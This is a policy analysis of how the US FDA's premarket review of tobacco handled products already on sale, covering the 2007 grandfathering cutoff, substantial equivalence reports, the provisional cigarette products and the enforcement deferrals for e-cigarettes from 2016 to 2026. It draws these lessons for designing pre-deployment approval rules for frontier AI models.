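# US tobacco premarket review and its grandfathering cutoff: lessons for pre-deployment approval of frontier AI

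## What is premarket authorisation, and why look to tobacco for lessons about AI?

Premarket authorisation is a legal requirement that a regulator review a product and give permission before a company can sell it. Governments apply it to medicines and aircraft, and since 2009 the United States has applied it to tobacco. According to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*, a company needs a written FDA order before it can legally sell a new tobacco product, a category that now includes e-cigarettes. Products that were on the US market on 15 February 2007 are exempt.

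Some AI researchers, company heads and legislators have backed the same kind of rule for the most capable AI systems. Under this rule, called pre-deployment approval, a system could not be released to users until a regulator approved it. Anyone who drafts such a rule now has to decide what to do about the systems people already use, as Congress and the FDA had to do with tobacco products.

### How authorisation differs from liability, voluntary testing and notification

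In 1938, after a medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company had shipped 633 crates of the medicine, a liquid form of the strep throat drug sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for approval of AI models, begins with this episode.

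The lawmakers of 1938 could have chosen a milder option and relied on liability, which applies after the harm is done. The families sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the next company a reason to be careful, but no outsider has to review the product before it is sold. US AI developers already face some liability for negligence, which Salvador counts as one more cost of the risks a firm chooses to take.

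Or they could have encouraged voluntary testing. Massengill did test its product, but it chose the tests itself. The US government's current arrangement for frontier AI is voluntary in the same sense. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that directs officials to design a framework for early government access to new models. Under that framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may choose whether to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The text of the order, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, rules out reading it as creating a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

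Notification requires a company to tell the authorities something, but not to wait for an answer. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). With such a report, the FDA would have known what was in Massengill's bottles, but the report alone would not have kept them off the shelves.

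Officials can also have the power to block a release. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government stop unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Without a duty on the company to wait, such a power is still weaker than authorisation, because officials have to spot the danger and act before the release does harm.

Under premarket authorisation, a company must wait for approval before selling its product, and it carries the burden of proof. *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* requires the FDA to refuse a tobacco application if it finds a "lack of a showing" that sale of the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test that counts non-users as well as users. A gap in the applicant's evidence is therefore enough for refusal, and the FDA does not have to prove that the product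 is harmful. The agency has 180 days to decide, and it must withdraw an authorisation if it later finds that the product no longer meets the test.

Delay costs an applicant money when its product is not yet on sale, because it earns nothing from the product until the regulator authorises it. If the product is already on sale when the law begins to cover it, and the regulator lets it stay on sale during the review, the company earns more the longer the review takes. The regulator, rather than the company, then has the incentive to hurry. This explains much of what happened with e-cigarettes.

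### Grandfathering and the cutoff date

Grandfathering means exempting products already on the market at a set date, called the cutoff date, from a new requirement such as premarket review.

Suppose a city lets shops sell only wood stove models that its inspectors have approved, but exempts every model on sale on 31 December 2029. Shops can keep selling a smoky model from 1995 indefinitely, while a much cleaner one released in February 2030 has to wait for inspection. The cutoff separates stoves by age, which may have little to do with how much they smoke. The city will also have to decide whether a manufacturer that redesigns the 1995 model's firebox can keep selling it under the exemption.

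The cutoff date for US tobacco is 15 February 2007. Congress decided that any modification turns an exempt product into a new one, which needs an order. The FDA called exempt products "grandfathered" until August 2022, when it switched to "pre-existing", according to its *Pre-Existing Tobacco Products*. Manufacturers do not have to register an exemption, but those that ask the FDA to confirm one must send dated evidence of sale, such as invoices or catalogue pages.

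Lawmakers and regulators have other ways to let existing products stay on sale. They can set a transition period, which gives makers a limited time to keep selling their products while they apply for authorisation. Or the regulator can use enforcement discretion, choosing not to act against products that are sold unlawfully. A grandfathered product is lawful indefinitely, but one sold under enforcement discretion remains unlawful, and its maker depends on the regulator continuing not to act. Most e-cigarettes were too new for the 2007 exemption and ended up in this second position.

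### The agency, the law and the products

The FDA, an agency within the US Department of Health and Human Services, oversees medicines, vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, much of the food supply and tobacco. Salvador cites an estimate that the products it regulates make up 20 percent of US consumer spending. The FDA's usual test for medical products is whether they are safe and effective. No cigarette could pass that test, so Congress wrote the separate public health test for tobacco.

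The FDA's power over tobacco comes from the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which the news service HealthDay dates to 22 June 2009. The Act applied at first to cigarettes and a few other products, but Congress let the FDA extend it to others. In 2016 the agency extended it to all remaining tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, through what is known as the deeming rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*.

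An e-cigarette turns a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. Some have refillable tanks, some take replaceable cartridges or pods, and some are disposable. A nicotine pouch sits between the gum and the lip. It contains no tobacco leaf, though its nicotine may be extracted from leaf or made synthetically. US law classes both as tobacco products (FDA, *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization*, 2026).

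Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In August 2024 Salvador gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples, and the developers of all three have since released much stronger models. So if lawmakers set a cutoff date that exempts existing frontier models, those models will probably not stay at the frontier for long, though people may go on using them.

### Why tobacco is an informative case

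People who want approval rules for AI tend to model them on aviation or medicine. Salvador draws mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, with the FDA's review of drugs as a second example. These are reasonable models for the design of the review itself, but in both fields the product under review is typically not yet on sale. An AI regulator would begin its work with frontier models already in wide use.

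The FDA was in that position with e-cigarettes. When it extended the law in 2016, millions of the products it now had to review were already on sale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Tobacco Products* (September 2026) that the FDA received just over 1,000 applications in 2018 and 2019 combined, then more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021. Almost 132,000 of those still had no completed review at the end of 2025. From 2018 to 2025, a completed review took 507 days on average.

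In a complaint against the FDA, the tobacco company Altria (2026) alleges that the agency has never complied with the 180-day limit, even for the products that the Act covered from the start. As the plaintiff, Altria has reason to make the FDA's record look bad. The GAO has no such stake, and its average also suggests that the review system does not run on time.

The products also changed while the FDA was deciding how to regulate them. In April 2020 it aimed its enforcement at certain flavoured e-cigarettes with cartridges, because 2019 survey data had shown that young people overwhelmingly preferred them. Young users then took up flavoured disposables. In the 2025 survey, 66.3 percent of school students who used e-cigarettes said they most often used disposables, while 12.0 percent said pods or cartridges. The FDA withdrew the 2020 policy in May 2026. AI developers release new models faster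 than this, so an AI regulator would probably face the problem of rules that target last year's products at least as often.

Tobacco is most useful here because the FDA repeatedly had to decide whether to clear unauthorised products from the shops or let them stay. Its current policy, from May 2026, is that e-cigarettes and pouches without an order are illegal, but that it will generally not prioritise enforcement against those with an application far enough along in review. To qualify, flavoured e-cigarettes must also meet a condition about the data in the application. One reason the agency gives for limiting enforcement is that it "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product".

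### What one case can and cannot show

Tobacco is a single case, so it cannot show how often approval rules lead to a backlog or how long an AI regulator would take to review a model. The figure of 507 days comes from one agency and one set of applications. Even the 2016 rule's effects on the tobacco market are partly guesswork, because no one can observe how e-cigarettes would have spread in the United States without it.

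A single well-documented case can show how something went wrong, step by step, and under which conditions. Someone designing rules for AI can then ask whether the same conditions would hold. The tobacco backlog arose because a very large number of products each needed an application, and because the makers of products already on sale faced a common deadline. A frontier AI model cost over a hundred million dollars to train even in 2024, so Salvador expects the pool of models under review to be small. The pool would be larger, and the comparison with tobacco closer, if the regulator treated each update or adapted version as a new product, as US law does with tobacco. The tobacco backlog is therefore no reason to predict one for AI, but it is a reason to examine how the rules define a "new" product.

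Tobacco differs from frontier AI in two main ways. First, tobacco's harms are well known and build up slowly in the people who use it, while AI's harms are uncertain, could be sudden and could fall on people who never used the product. Second, a few developers make the leading AI models and can alter many of them after release, whereas a cigarette maker can't change a cigarette it has sold.

US tobacco review is also still changing. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in August 2026 that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes amounted to a rule, made without the public consultation the law requires. The agency now has to "rethink" the rule or adopt it properly. A month later the FDA (2026) announced that it might replace its whole framework for full applications, citing its experience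 with the rules, the growth of an illicit market and the pace at which new products appear.

### Timeline

The dates for tobacco come mostly from the FDA, and the one for AI from the Washington Examiner and Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2007 | Cutoff date: tobacco products on the US market on this day need no authorisation |
| 22 June 2009 | The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act becomes law and gives the FDA authority over tobacco |
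| 8 August 2016 | The deeming rule takes effect and extends the law to e-cigarettes, cigars and other products |
| 9 September 2020 | Court-ordered deadline for applications from makers of newly covered products that were on sale on 8 August 2016 |
| 12 October 2021 | The FDA authorises an e-cigarette, Vuse Solo, for the first time |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs the order on voluntary early government access to frontier AI models |
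| 28 September 2026 | The FDA announces that it will consider new rules to replace its framework for full tobacco applications |

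## Which products did the 2007 cutoff exempt, and what followed?

The 2007 cutoff permanently exempted the tobacco products that Americans were already using. The Act at first covered only cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco such as snuff, so makers of those products benefited first.

The statute exempts products marketed "as of" 15 February 2007, which the FDA reads as "on" that date. A cigarette that its maker dropped in 2006 and brought back in 2010 would therefore count as new. A product that was in a test market that day is exempt.

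A company that wants the FDA to confirm the status of its products has to file a separate request for each one, giving the exact brand name used in 2007 and details that set the product apart, such as its length, diameter or flavour. The FDA does not commit to a date for its answer. It asks once for missing evidence and allows 30 days for the reply, though a company whose request fails can file again. The agency publishes the results in its *Standalone Pre-Existing Tobacco Product Determinations* database, which covers only products whose makers asked, so it is not a full list of exempt products.

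### What the FDA can still do about an exempt product

The exemption covers only premarket review. Makers of exempt cigarettes still pay fees to the FDA, register their factories and admit its inspectors. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill that became law, *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), the FDA can also order changes to products already on sale through product standards, which are rules that apply to every product of a given type. A standard can, for example, require makers to remove an ingredient or reduce a harmful substance in the smoke. Congress wrote one such standard into the law itself, which bans cigarettes with a characterising flavour other than tobacco or menthol.

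For a product standard, though, the FDA has to make the case. The procedure appears in the House text of 2008, U.S. Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, which the final law closely followed. The agency has to publish a proposal, take comments for at least 60 days, find that the standard is appropriate for the protection of the public health, and then normally wait at least a year before the standard takes effect. An earlier Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2007), would have required anyone challenging a standard for an ingredient the FDA had found harmful to prove that the standard would not reduce the risk. The House text only invites objectors to send in evidence.

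Two further limits protect cigarettes as a class. The FDA can order a recall only for a defect "not ordinarily contained in tobacco products on the market", so it cannot recall cigarettes for the ordinary harm of smoking. It also cannot ban all cigarettes or require makers to cut nicotine to zero.

Incomplete evidence therefore keeps a new product off the market but leaves an exempt one on it.

### Why the date falls two years before the Act

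Two representatives and two senators introduced the bill on 15 February 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2014 three House Republicans, John Boehner, Kevin McCarthy and Fred Upton, wrote that Congress had chosen that date as the cutoff for this reason, as reported in Convenience Store News' *Senators Take Aim at Tobacco Regulation Grandfather Date*. This was nearly right, but the Senate text of that day still had a cutoff of 1 June 2003, probably left over from a version introduced in the Congress of 2003–2004. The House text of 2008 had the new date, and the sponsors kept it when they reintroduced the bill in 2009. The cutoff was 28 months old by the time the Act became law.

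A cutoff in the past has the advantage that companies cannot rush products onto the market to beat it. A cutoff on the day of enactment would have given manufacturers more than two years of warning. But Congress lost much of this advantage by setting a second deadline, in March 2011, for products that had missed the first.

### How substantial equivalence works

A changed version of an exempt product counts as new, but Congress provided a shorter route to market for it than the full application. Congress borrowed this route, called substantial equivalence, from the rules for medical devices. The current regulation is in eCFR's *Exemption Requests and Substantial Equivalence Reports*.

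A company that wants to sell a 2007 cigarette with a longer filter starts by naming a predicate product, the older product with which the FDA will compare the new one. The predicate must have been on general sale on 15 February 2007 (test marketing does not count), or the FDA must already have found it substantially equivalent to an older product. It may be a discontinued product, unless the FDA had it taken off the market. If the company picks a later product as its predicate, it must still include enough information in its report for the FDA to judge whether the new cigarette is equivalent to one from 2007. Without that rule, a series of small changes could add up to a very different cigarette.

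The company then compares the two products' characteristics, meaning their materials, ingredients, design, composition, heating source and other features. If the characteristics are the same, the new product passes. Under the FDA's January 2011 guidance, they counted as the same only if the two products were identical except for a minimal number of substituted ingredients or materials, according to *A Look at FDA's New Substantial Equivalence Requirements for Tobacco Products* (McGrath and Peterson, 2011). McGrath and Peterson, lawyers at a firm with a food and drug practice, worried that even a small change in the amount of one ingredient might fail this test.

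The longer filter would probably fail that test too, so the company would have to show that the difference does not raise "different questions of public health". The FDA's example of a change that does raise them is one that increases the health risk to users, or harms non-users by causing more of them to start smoking. The agency can ask for laboratory or clinical data on this.

The company has to file its report at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, and then wait for an FDA order. Congress gave the FDA a deadline for reviewing full applications but not for these reports.

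The comparison is always with an old tobacco product, so a new cigarette that is as deadly as one from 2007 can pass without its maker having to show that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of the public health.

The FDA may exempt a product from the equivalence report if the maker has only added an additive, removed one or changed its quantity, and if the agency considers the change minor. The maker must certify that the change does not make the product more toxic, more addictive or more appealing to minors. Few companies used this route at first. GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013) counted 23 requests by January 2013, and the FDA turned down 20 of them that June. FDA officials said the number was low because manufacturers rarely change additives alone. Industry representatives blamed the agency for not explaining what "minor" meant. The FDA had left the word undefined because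 it lacked the experience to define it.

Substantial equivalence also favours companies that already had many products in 2007. A report must include detailed data on the predicate, which manufacturers treat as trade secrets, so in practice a company has to use one of its own products. McGrath and Peterson pointed out that the FDA made this worse by allowing only one predicate per report, whereas makers of medical devices can combine several. A company founded in 2010 has no 2007 product of its own, and its rivals have no reason to share their data.

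### The provisional products

If a product first went on sale after 15 February 2007 and before 22 March 2011, and its maker filed an equivalence report by 22 March 2011, the maker could go on selling it unless the FDA found that it was not substantially equivalent. The FDA calls these products provisional. Companies must get FDA authorization before selling other new products.

GAO counted 3,165 provisional reports, of which 3,115 arrived in the last three weeks before the deadline. Some covered several products, and the FDA split these into separate reports, which added another 382. The agency later put the total at nearly 3,600.

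According to *Substantial Equivalence*, a 2015 commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, companies were trying to get as many products as possible onto the market before the deadline. Some surely were, but the rush of reports is weaker evidence of this than it seems. A report filed on the last day protected a product as well as one filed a year earlier, so companies had little reason to file early. The FDA also didn't publish its guidance on what a report should contain until 5 January 2011, eleven weeks before the deadline. And many reports covered changes that had little to do with beating the deadline. Most states had by then required cigarettes with paper that is less likely to start a fire, and a company that switched to this paper after the cutoff had to file a report for every brand that used it.

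Review was slow from the start. The median provisional report, for a product already on sale, took about a year and nine months to get through the first two steps, in which staff checked only whether the FDA had authority over the product and whether the report was complete. For products not yet on sale, the median was about six months. The FDA issued its first six decisions in June 2013, two approvals and four refusals, and none concerned a provisional product.

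The FDA had enough money to review the reports. By the end of the 2012 fiscal year, it had not yet spent $603 million of the nearly $1.1 billion in fees it had collected from the tobacco industry. Officials told GAO that they lacked experienced reviewers, that new staff needed training before they could start, and that their computer systems were slow. Their biggest complaint was about the reports themselves. The agency had to write to companies for missing information on 2,559 of 3,788 provisional and ordinary reports.

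The FDA had also decided in the summer of 2011 to review the provisional reports second. Officials gave GAO three reasons: the products could legally stay on sale in the meantime, so many reports had arrived on a single day that reviewing them in order of arrival made no sense, and the agency needed time to work out which ones mattered most for health. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary objected that this was the wrong order for public health, because the products left waiting were the ones that could already be doing harm. The objection is sound on health grounds, but companies waiting to launch products had far more reason to press the FDA for an answer than companies already selling theirs.

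The first removals came in February 2014, when the FDA ordered four provisional products off the market. UCSF (2014) noted that none came from a major manufacturer and that 3,513 others were still on sale. The first order against a large company came on 15 September 2015 and covered four R.J. Reynolds products, including Camel Crush Bold, a cigarette with a pellet that releases menthol when squeezed. Reynolds had filed its report four days before the 2011 deadline without naming a predicate. The FDA noticed almost at once, wrote to the company repeatedly, and gave it until May 2013 to name one. Reynolds then chose a menthol cigarette with no pellet. The FDA concluded that the two were not equivalent, but corresponded further with Reynolds about whether it could switch predicates before finally refusing. The incomplete report had kept Camel Crush Bold on sale for four and a half years.

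The commentary argued that the FDA should have rejected incomplete reports. In this case the FDA clearly should have, but rejecting every incomplete report would have been harsh, because so many had gaps and the companies had been given so little time to work with the guidance. The FDA could have avoided the dilemma by publishing its requirements well before the deadline.

By March 2018 the agency had resolved a little over 1,000 of the provisional reports:

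| Outcome by 1 March 2018 | Provisional reports |
|---|---|
| Maker withdrew the report | 847 |
| FDA found the product substantially equivalent | 107 |
| FDA found it not substantially equivalent, so sales had to stop | 84 |
| FDA cancelled the report | 23 |
| FDA refused to accept the report | 14 |

The FDA refused 44 percent of the 191 provisional products it ruled on, compared with 25 percent in its rulings on ordinary reports (FDA, 2018). This gap does not prove that provisional products were worse, because the FDA had deliberately started with those most likely to raise new health questions, and some refusals were due to missing information. The withdrawals are not much evidence either, because companies do not have to explain them.

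On 5 April 2018 the FDA announced that it would keep reviewing about 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 remaining provisional reports and stop reviewing the other 1,500 or so, which it judged less likely to raise different questions of public health. The FDA (2018) explained in a separate notice that many of the reports it was setting aside were for cigarettes whose only change was the fire-safe paper, and about a third were for roll-your-own products, including rolling papers. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the agency, said the change would let staff concentrate on the products that mattered more. The FDA could stop these reviews because Congress had never required it to review provisional reports.

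The makers of the dropped products can keep selling them as long as they do not change them. In effect, the FDA granted a second exemption, with a cutoff up to four years later than the one Congress chose. A dropped product returns to the review queue if new information suggests a greater risk, or if the FDA comes to doubt that it was on sale in the period. Its maker also cannot use it as a predicate to bring further products to market, a limit Congress did not put on the original exemption.

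### Old cigarettes and new products

Cigarettes kept their place on the market without anyone having to justify it. In 2009 the House committee put the number of adult smokers at about 43 million, or 19.8 percent of adults, and the deaths from smoking at more than 400,000 a year. Ten years later 34.1 million adults smoked, according to the Congressional Research Service, which gave an estimate of 480,000 deaths a year or more. (The two death figures come from different estimates, so they do not show that deaths rose.)

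US cigarette sales fell from a peak of 636.5 billion in 1981 to 190.2 billion in 2021, according to Myers (2023), *FTC Report Shows U.S. Cigarette Sales Fell to Under 200 Billion*. In 2022 the major manufacturers sold or gave away 173.5 billion cigarettes, 8.8 percent fewer than the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *2022 Cigarette Report*, which publishes the companies' own data. The decline began almost three decades before the Act, so the exemption should not be credited or blamed for it. But the figures show how large the exempt market still was thirteen years into premarket review.

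Products that differ most from cigarettes were the hardest to get authorized. E-cigarettes burn no tobacco and are generally less harmful than cigarettes to an adult who switches completely, though they are not harmless and many of their users have been young. Boehner and his colleagues pointed out that most e-cigarettes did not exist in February 2007, so their makers would find almost no predicates. Using an old cigarette as the predicate would not have helped, because when the FDA sorted the provisional reports by risk, it put any product of a different type from its predicate in the top tier, as likely to raise different questions of public health. A difference could count against a product under this test even if it made the product safer. Makers of such products were left with the full application, and GAO found that the FDA had received no full applications by June 2013.

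Defenders of the exemption can reply that Congress had no real alternative. The FDA had tried to regulate tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it lacked the authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the Court reasoned in part that if the FDA had power over products as harmful as cigarettes, it would have to ban them, which Congress plainly did not intend. A law that put existing cigarettes through the public health test would also have led to a ban. Lawmakers had been trying to pass a tobacco bill since the late 1990s, and a version that threatened to take cigarettes away from 43 million people, most of them addicted, would have had little chance of passing. A ban would not necessarily have ended smoking either. Under the House text, the FDA had to consider whether even a product standard would create significant demand for contraband.

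This is a good argument for letting existing cigarettes stay on sale, but a weaker one for letting manufacturers use them as predicates to justify new ones. Congress could have let smokers keep their brands by exempting the cigarettes of 2007, and still required every new cigarette to pass the full test. The FDA later did something similar when it let the 1,500 dropped products stay on sale but refused to accept them as predicates. The drawback of such a rule is that a company that merely switched to fire-safe paper would have needed a full application, unless Congress made an exception for safety changes.

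The political argument does not explain the treatment of newer products either. Congress could have spared cigarettes without holding less harmful products to a stricter test, for instance by letting makers of new products show that they were much less dangerous than the cigarettes they would replace. Because the cutoff date was fixed, the disparity grew with time. The law applied the cutoff to cigarette makers about two years after that date, but the FDA did not extend it to e-cigarette makers until 2016, more than nine years after it.

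## What happened to e-cigarettes already on sale when the rules reached them in 2016?

On 8 August 2016 it became illegal to sell almost any e-cigarette in the United States without an FDA order. No e-cigarette had one, but shops kept selling them. Over the next ten years the FDA, a federal judge and Congress each set different terms for how long these products could stay on sale.

### Why the deeming rule came with no second exemption

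On 10 May 2016, the FDA published the deeming rule, *Deeming Tobacco Products to Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016). It extended the tobacco law to about 25,000 products, including e-cigarettes, cigars, and pipe and hookah tobacco. The cutoff date for these products remained 15 February 2007 because Congress had written it into the statute, which an agency cannot amend by regulation, although National Law Review (2016) described keeping the date as the FDA's choice. *Final deeming regulation at a glance*, a summary by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative, lists the 2007 date first among the things the rule did not change.

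Provisional products could stay on sale after March 2011, but there was no similar arrangement for products that the FDA added to the law later. When the rule took effect, every newly covered product on the market was therefore "suddenly noncompliant", as the FDA's lawyers put it in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (D. Md. 2019), except for those, such as some cigars, that were exempt because they had been on sale in February 2007. Anyone who sells a noncompliant product risks seizure of the stock, an injunction or prosecution. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), every e-cigarette that the FDA has authorised went through the full application.

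The FDA said it would not enforce the authorisation requirement for a limited time against e-cigarettes that were on sale on 8 August 2016. Products launched after that date had no such protection, and the FDA sent warning letters about some of them, including e-liquids called "Cherri Bombz" and "Heavy Custard Unicorn Cake".

Some members of Congress wanted a real exemption for e-cigarettes already on sale. *FDA Issues Deeming Tobacco Regulations*, from the convenience store trade association NACS, reports that on 19 April 2016 the House Appropriations Committee added an amendment to a spending bill that would have moved the cutoff for newly covered products to the date of the FDA's final rule. In return, e-cigarette makers would have had to meet battery safety standards and limit advertising to children, and shops would have had to sell face to face. The committee had approved a similar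 change in 2015, and Representatives Tom Cole and Sanford Bishop introduced it again as a separate bill in 2017. None of these proposals became law. The statute's definition of a new tobacco product still used the date 15 February 2007 when the FDA quoted it in May 2026.

The amendment would have exempted e-cigarettes on sale in 2016 from premarket review, as cigarettes on sale in 2007 were. But the FDA had to publish a proposal before it could issue the rule, so companies could have anticipated the new cutoff date and launched as many flavours as they liked before it. The exemption would also have covered Juul, a pod e-cigarette on sale since 2015 that became very popular with teenagers over the next three years.

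### The deferrals of 2016 and 2017

The FDA's first terms were fairly strict. A company had 12, 18 or 24 months to apply, depending on how complex its application was, and could then keep selling its product for 12 more months while the FDA reviewed the application. E-cigarette makers, who needed the full application, had until August 2018 to apply and until August 2019 to get a marketing order. The FDA said it set an end date because deferring enforcement indefinitely could expose young people to tobacco-related disease.

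In May 2017 the agency moved all these dates back by three months. That August it issued new guidance that gave makers of cigars and other products that burn tobacco until 2021 to apply, and makers of most e-cigarettes until 2022. The FDA also dropped the 12-month limit on review, so a product whose maker applied in time could stay on sale until the agency made a decision.

The FDA planned to use the extra years to write regulations on what applications should contain, develop product standards and publish more advice for applicants. Its leaders also thought e-cigarettes might help adult smokers quit cigarettes. These were reasonable aims, and after the rush of incomplete cigarette reports in 2011, the FDA had good reason to want to settle its requirements first. But the 2017 terms removed the incentive the 2016 terms had given companies to submit a good application early.

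### The Maryland ruling

In 2018 the American Academy of Pediatrics, several other health organisations and five doctors sued the FDA over the August 2017 guidance. They argued that the FDA had exceeded its powers under the Act, should have consulted the public first, and had not given adequate reasons.

The FDA's main defence, and a serious one, was that courts do not review how an agency uses its enforcement discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, partly because no agency can pursue every violation and officials are better placed than judges to choose among them. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* described the Maryland decision as going against a "tidal wave" of cases in which judges had refused to order the FDA to enforce the law.

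Judge Paul Grimm ruled against the FDA on 15 May 2019. He held that the guidance was not the kind of discretionary decision that courts must leave alone. The FDA had suspended the authorisation requirement for whole classes of product, for years, and had told companies so in advance, rather than looking at particular products and deciding that some were less urgent.

The FDA summarised the rest of Grimm's reasoning in a 2023 letter that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes. He found that the agency had gone against the purpose of the Act by allowing sales of unapproved products for five years or more. He also found that a blanket suspension of premarket review amounted to amending or revoking the requirement, which only Congress can do. Because the FDA would review products while people were already using them, it had in effect replaced premarket review with review after sale. Grimm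 also held that a change of this size needed a period of public comment, which the FDA had skipped.

The ruling still allowed some deferral. Both sides accepted that the FDA could give makers of newly covered products some time to comply, and the health organisations had said so in their comments on the proposed deeming rule, so neither side disputed the 2016 terms. Grimm did not say exactly how long a deferral could lawfully last, which left the FDA room to try again in 2026.

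### A deadline set by the court

When the court struck down the 2017 guidance, the deadlines that the guidance had replaced had already passed, so without some further arrangement every e-cigarette would have been open to enforcement at once. The plaintiffs asked the court to give makers 120 days to apply. The FDA replied that this would abruptly clear the market, with a "genuine risk" that former smokers addicted to nicotine would go back to cigarettes. It also feared a flood of hurried applications. If the court was going to set a deadline, the FDA preferred ten months.

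The e-cigarette industry argued that companies could not finish their applications without more formal guidance. Judge Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland called this disingenuous in his order of 12 July 2019. The statute already listed what an application had to contain, the FDA had published draft guidance for e-cigarettes in May 2016, and it had issued 12 orders on full applications and 1,070 on equivalence reports since 2013. Grimm found "a shockingly low rate of filings" and wrote that without a deadline companies would use every available delay to keep their products on sale.

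The companies had some justification for waiting. The FDA had told them they had until 2022, and it published its final e-cigarette guidance only in June 2019, a month after the ruling. A company that spent millions on an application in 2018 would have gained nothing over a rival that waited. The low rate of filings is good evidence that companies wait when the regulator lets them, but it doesn't show that they acted in bad faith.

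Grimm adopted the ten-month deadline the FDA had proposed for applications. They were due by 12 May 2020, but in April, during the coronavirus pandemic, the court moved the deadline to 9 September 2020. Products whose makers applied in time could stay on sale for up to one year from the date of application while the FDA considered them.

The FDA also issued new enforcement guidance in 2020, this time after considering more than 15,000 public comments. It targeted the flavoured cartridges, products marketed to minors, and products whose makers did too little to keep minors from buying them. Its exception for menthol and tobacco flavours left adult smokers with some choice. The court deadline brought in applications for millions of products, far more than the FDA could review in a year. From September 2021, makers who had applied on time and were still waiting had no protection from enforcement.

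### How Congress handled synthetic nicotine

Meanwhile, some manufacturers had switched to nicotine made in a laboratory. The Act covered only products made or derived from tobacco, so they claimed the FDA had no authority over theirs. In March 2022 Congress changed the definition to cover nicotine from any source, and this time it set the transition rules in the law itself.

The change took effect on 14 April 2022. A company with a synthetic nicotine product already on the market had 30 days, until 14 May, to apply. If it did, it could keep selling the product until 13 July, 90 days after the law took effect. From then on the product was unlawful without an order, even if the FDA had not finished reviewing the application. The transition did not cover a product if the FDA had already refused a version of it made with nicotine from tobacco.

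The FDA had no power to extend the dates because they were in the statute. In June 2022, an e-cigarette trade association asked the agency to let certain synthetic nicotine liquids stay on sale while their applications were pending. The FDA refused in February 2023, citing the Maryland ruling, and said it had no authority to allow such sales.

Thirty days was long enough only for a company whose application was nearly ready, and the FDA could not realistically review the applications in the 60 days that followed. The transition mainly gave companies short notice to leave the market. The dates Congress set did settle the products' legal status, but they did not make it easier for officials to find and remove the products that companies kept selling.

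The table lists the terms on which an e-cigarette maker could keep selling while it waited. In 2026 the FDA again removed the time limit.

| Terms | Who set them | Deadline to apply | Time on sale during review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeming rule, May 2016 | FDA | August 2018 | 12 months after the deadline |
| First extension, May 2017 | FDA | November 2018 | 12 months after the deadline |
| Guidance, August 2017 | FDA | 2022 | Until the FDA decides |
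| Court order, July 2019, amended April 2020 | Maryland court | 9 September 2020 | Up to one year from application |
| Synthetic nicotine law, 2022 | Congress | 14 May 2022 | Until 13 July 2022 |
| Guidance, May 2026 | FDA | None | Until the FDA decides |

### The 2026 guidance

In March 2026 the FDA still held that a pending application did not entitle a company to sell a product. In October 2025 it had told R.J. Reynolds that selling the Vuse One, an e-cigarette with an application under review, was illegal. At a conference in March 2026, Bret Koplow, the acting director of the FDA's tobacco centre, was asked whether the agency would publish a list of products with pending applications. He opposed the idea because a list could help companies sell products that no agency scientist had reviewed.

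On 8 May 2026 the FDA issued guidance adopting two measures it had been resisting. It will generally not prioritise enforcement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications have passed two preliminary checks, acceptance and filing, and it will publish a list of these products. In these checks, staff look at whether an application is complete enough to review, not whether the product would benefit public health. For an e-cigarette with a flavour other than tobacco, the FDA must also have determined that the application includes the data needed to assess that benefit, but it need not have found the data favourable.

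These checks do exclude some companies. According to the FDA, many applications have failed them for lack of basic information, such as a full list of ingredients or the levels of harmful substances in the aerosol. The FDA may also act against a qualifying product if it looks like a toy or a phone, shows a cartoon character, has a high nicotine content or lacks child-resistant packaging. It warns makers that being on the list does not affect whether they will get an order.

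The application must date from 4 November 2021 or later, when the FDA's current rules for applications took effect. A company that met the court's 2020 deadline and is still waiting for a decision cannot rely on that application. The FDA presumably wanted to favour applications in the newer, more detailed format, but this is hard on the companies that did what the court told them.

More importantly, the earlier deferrals in 2016, in 2017 and under the court order let products stay on sale only if they were already on sale on 8 August 2016. The 2026 guidance has no such cutoff. A company can develop a new e-cigarette, file an application and start selling once the application passes the preliminary checks. These products were never part of the unregulated market, so for them the FDA is no longer managing a transition from it.

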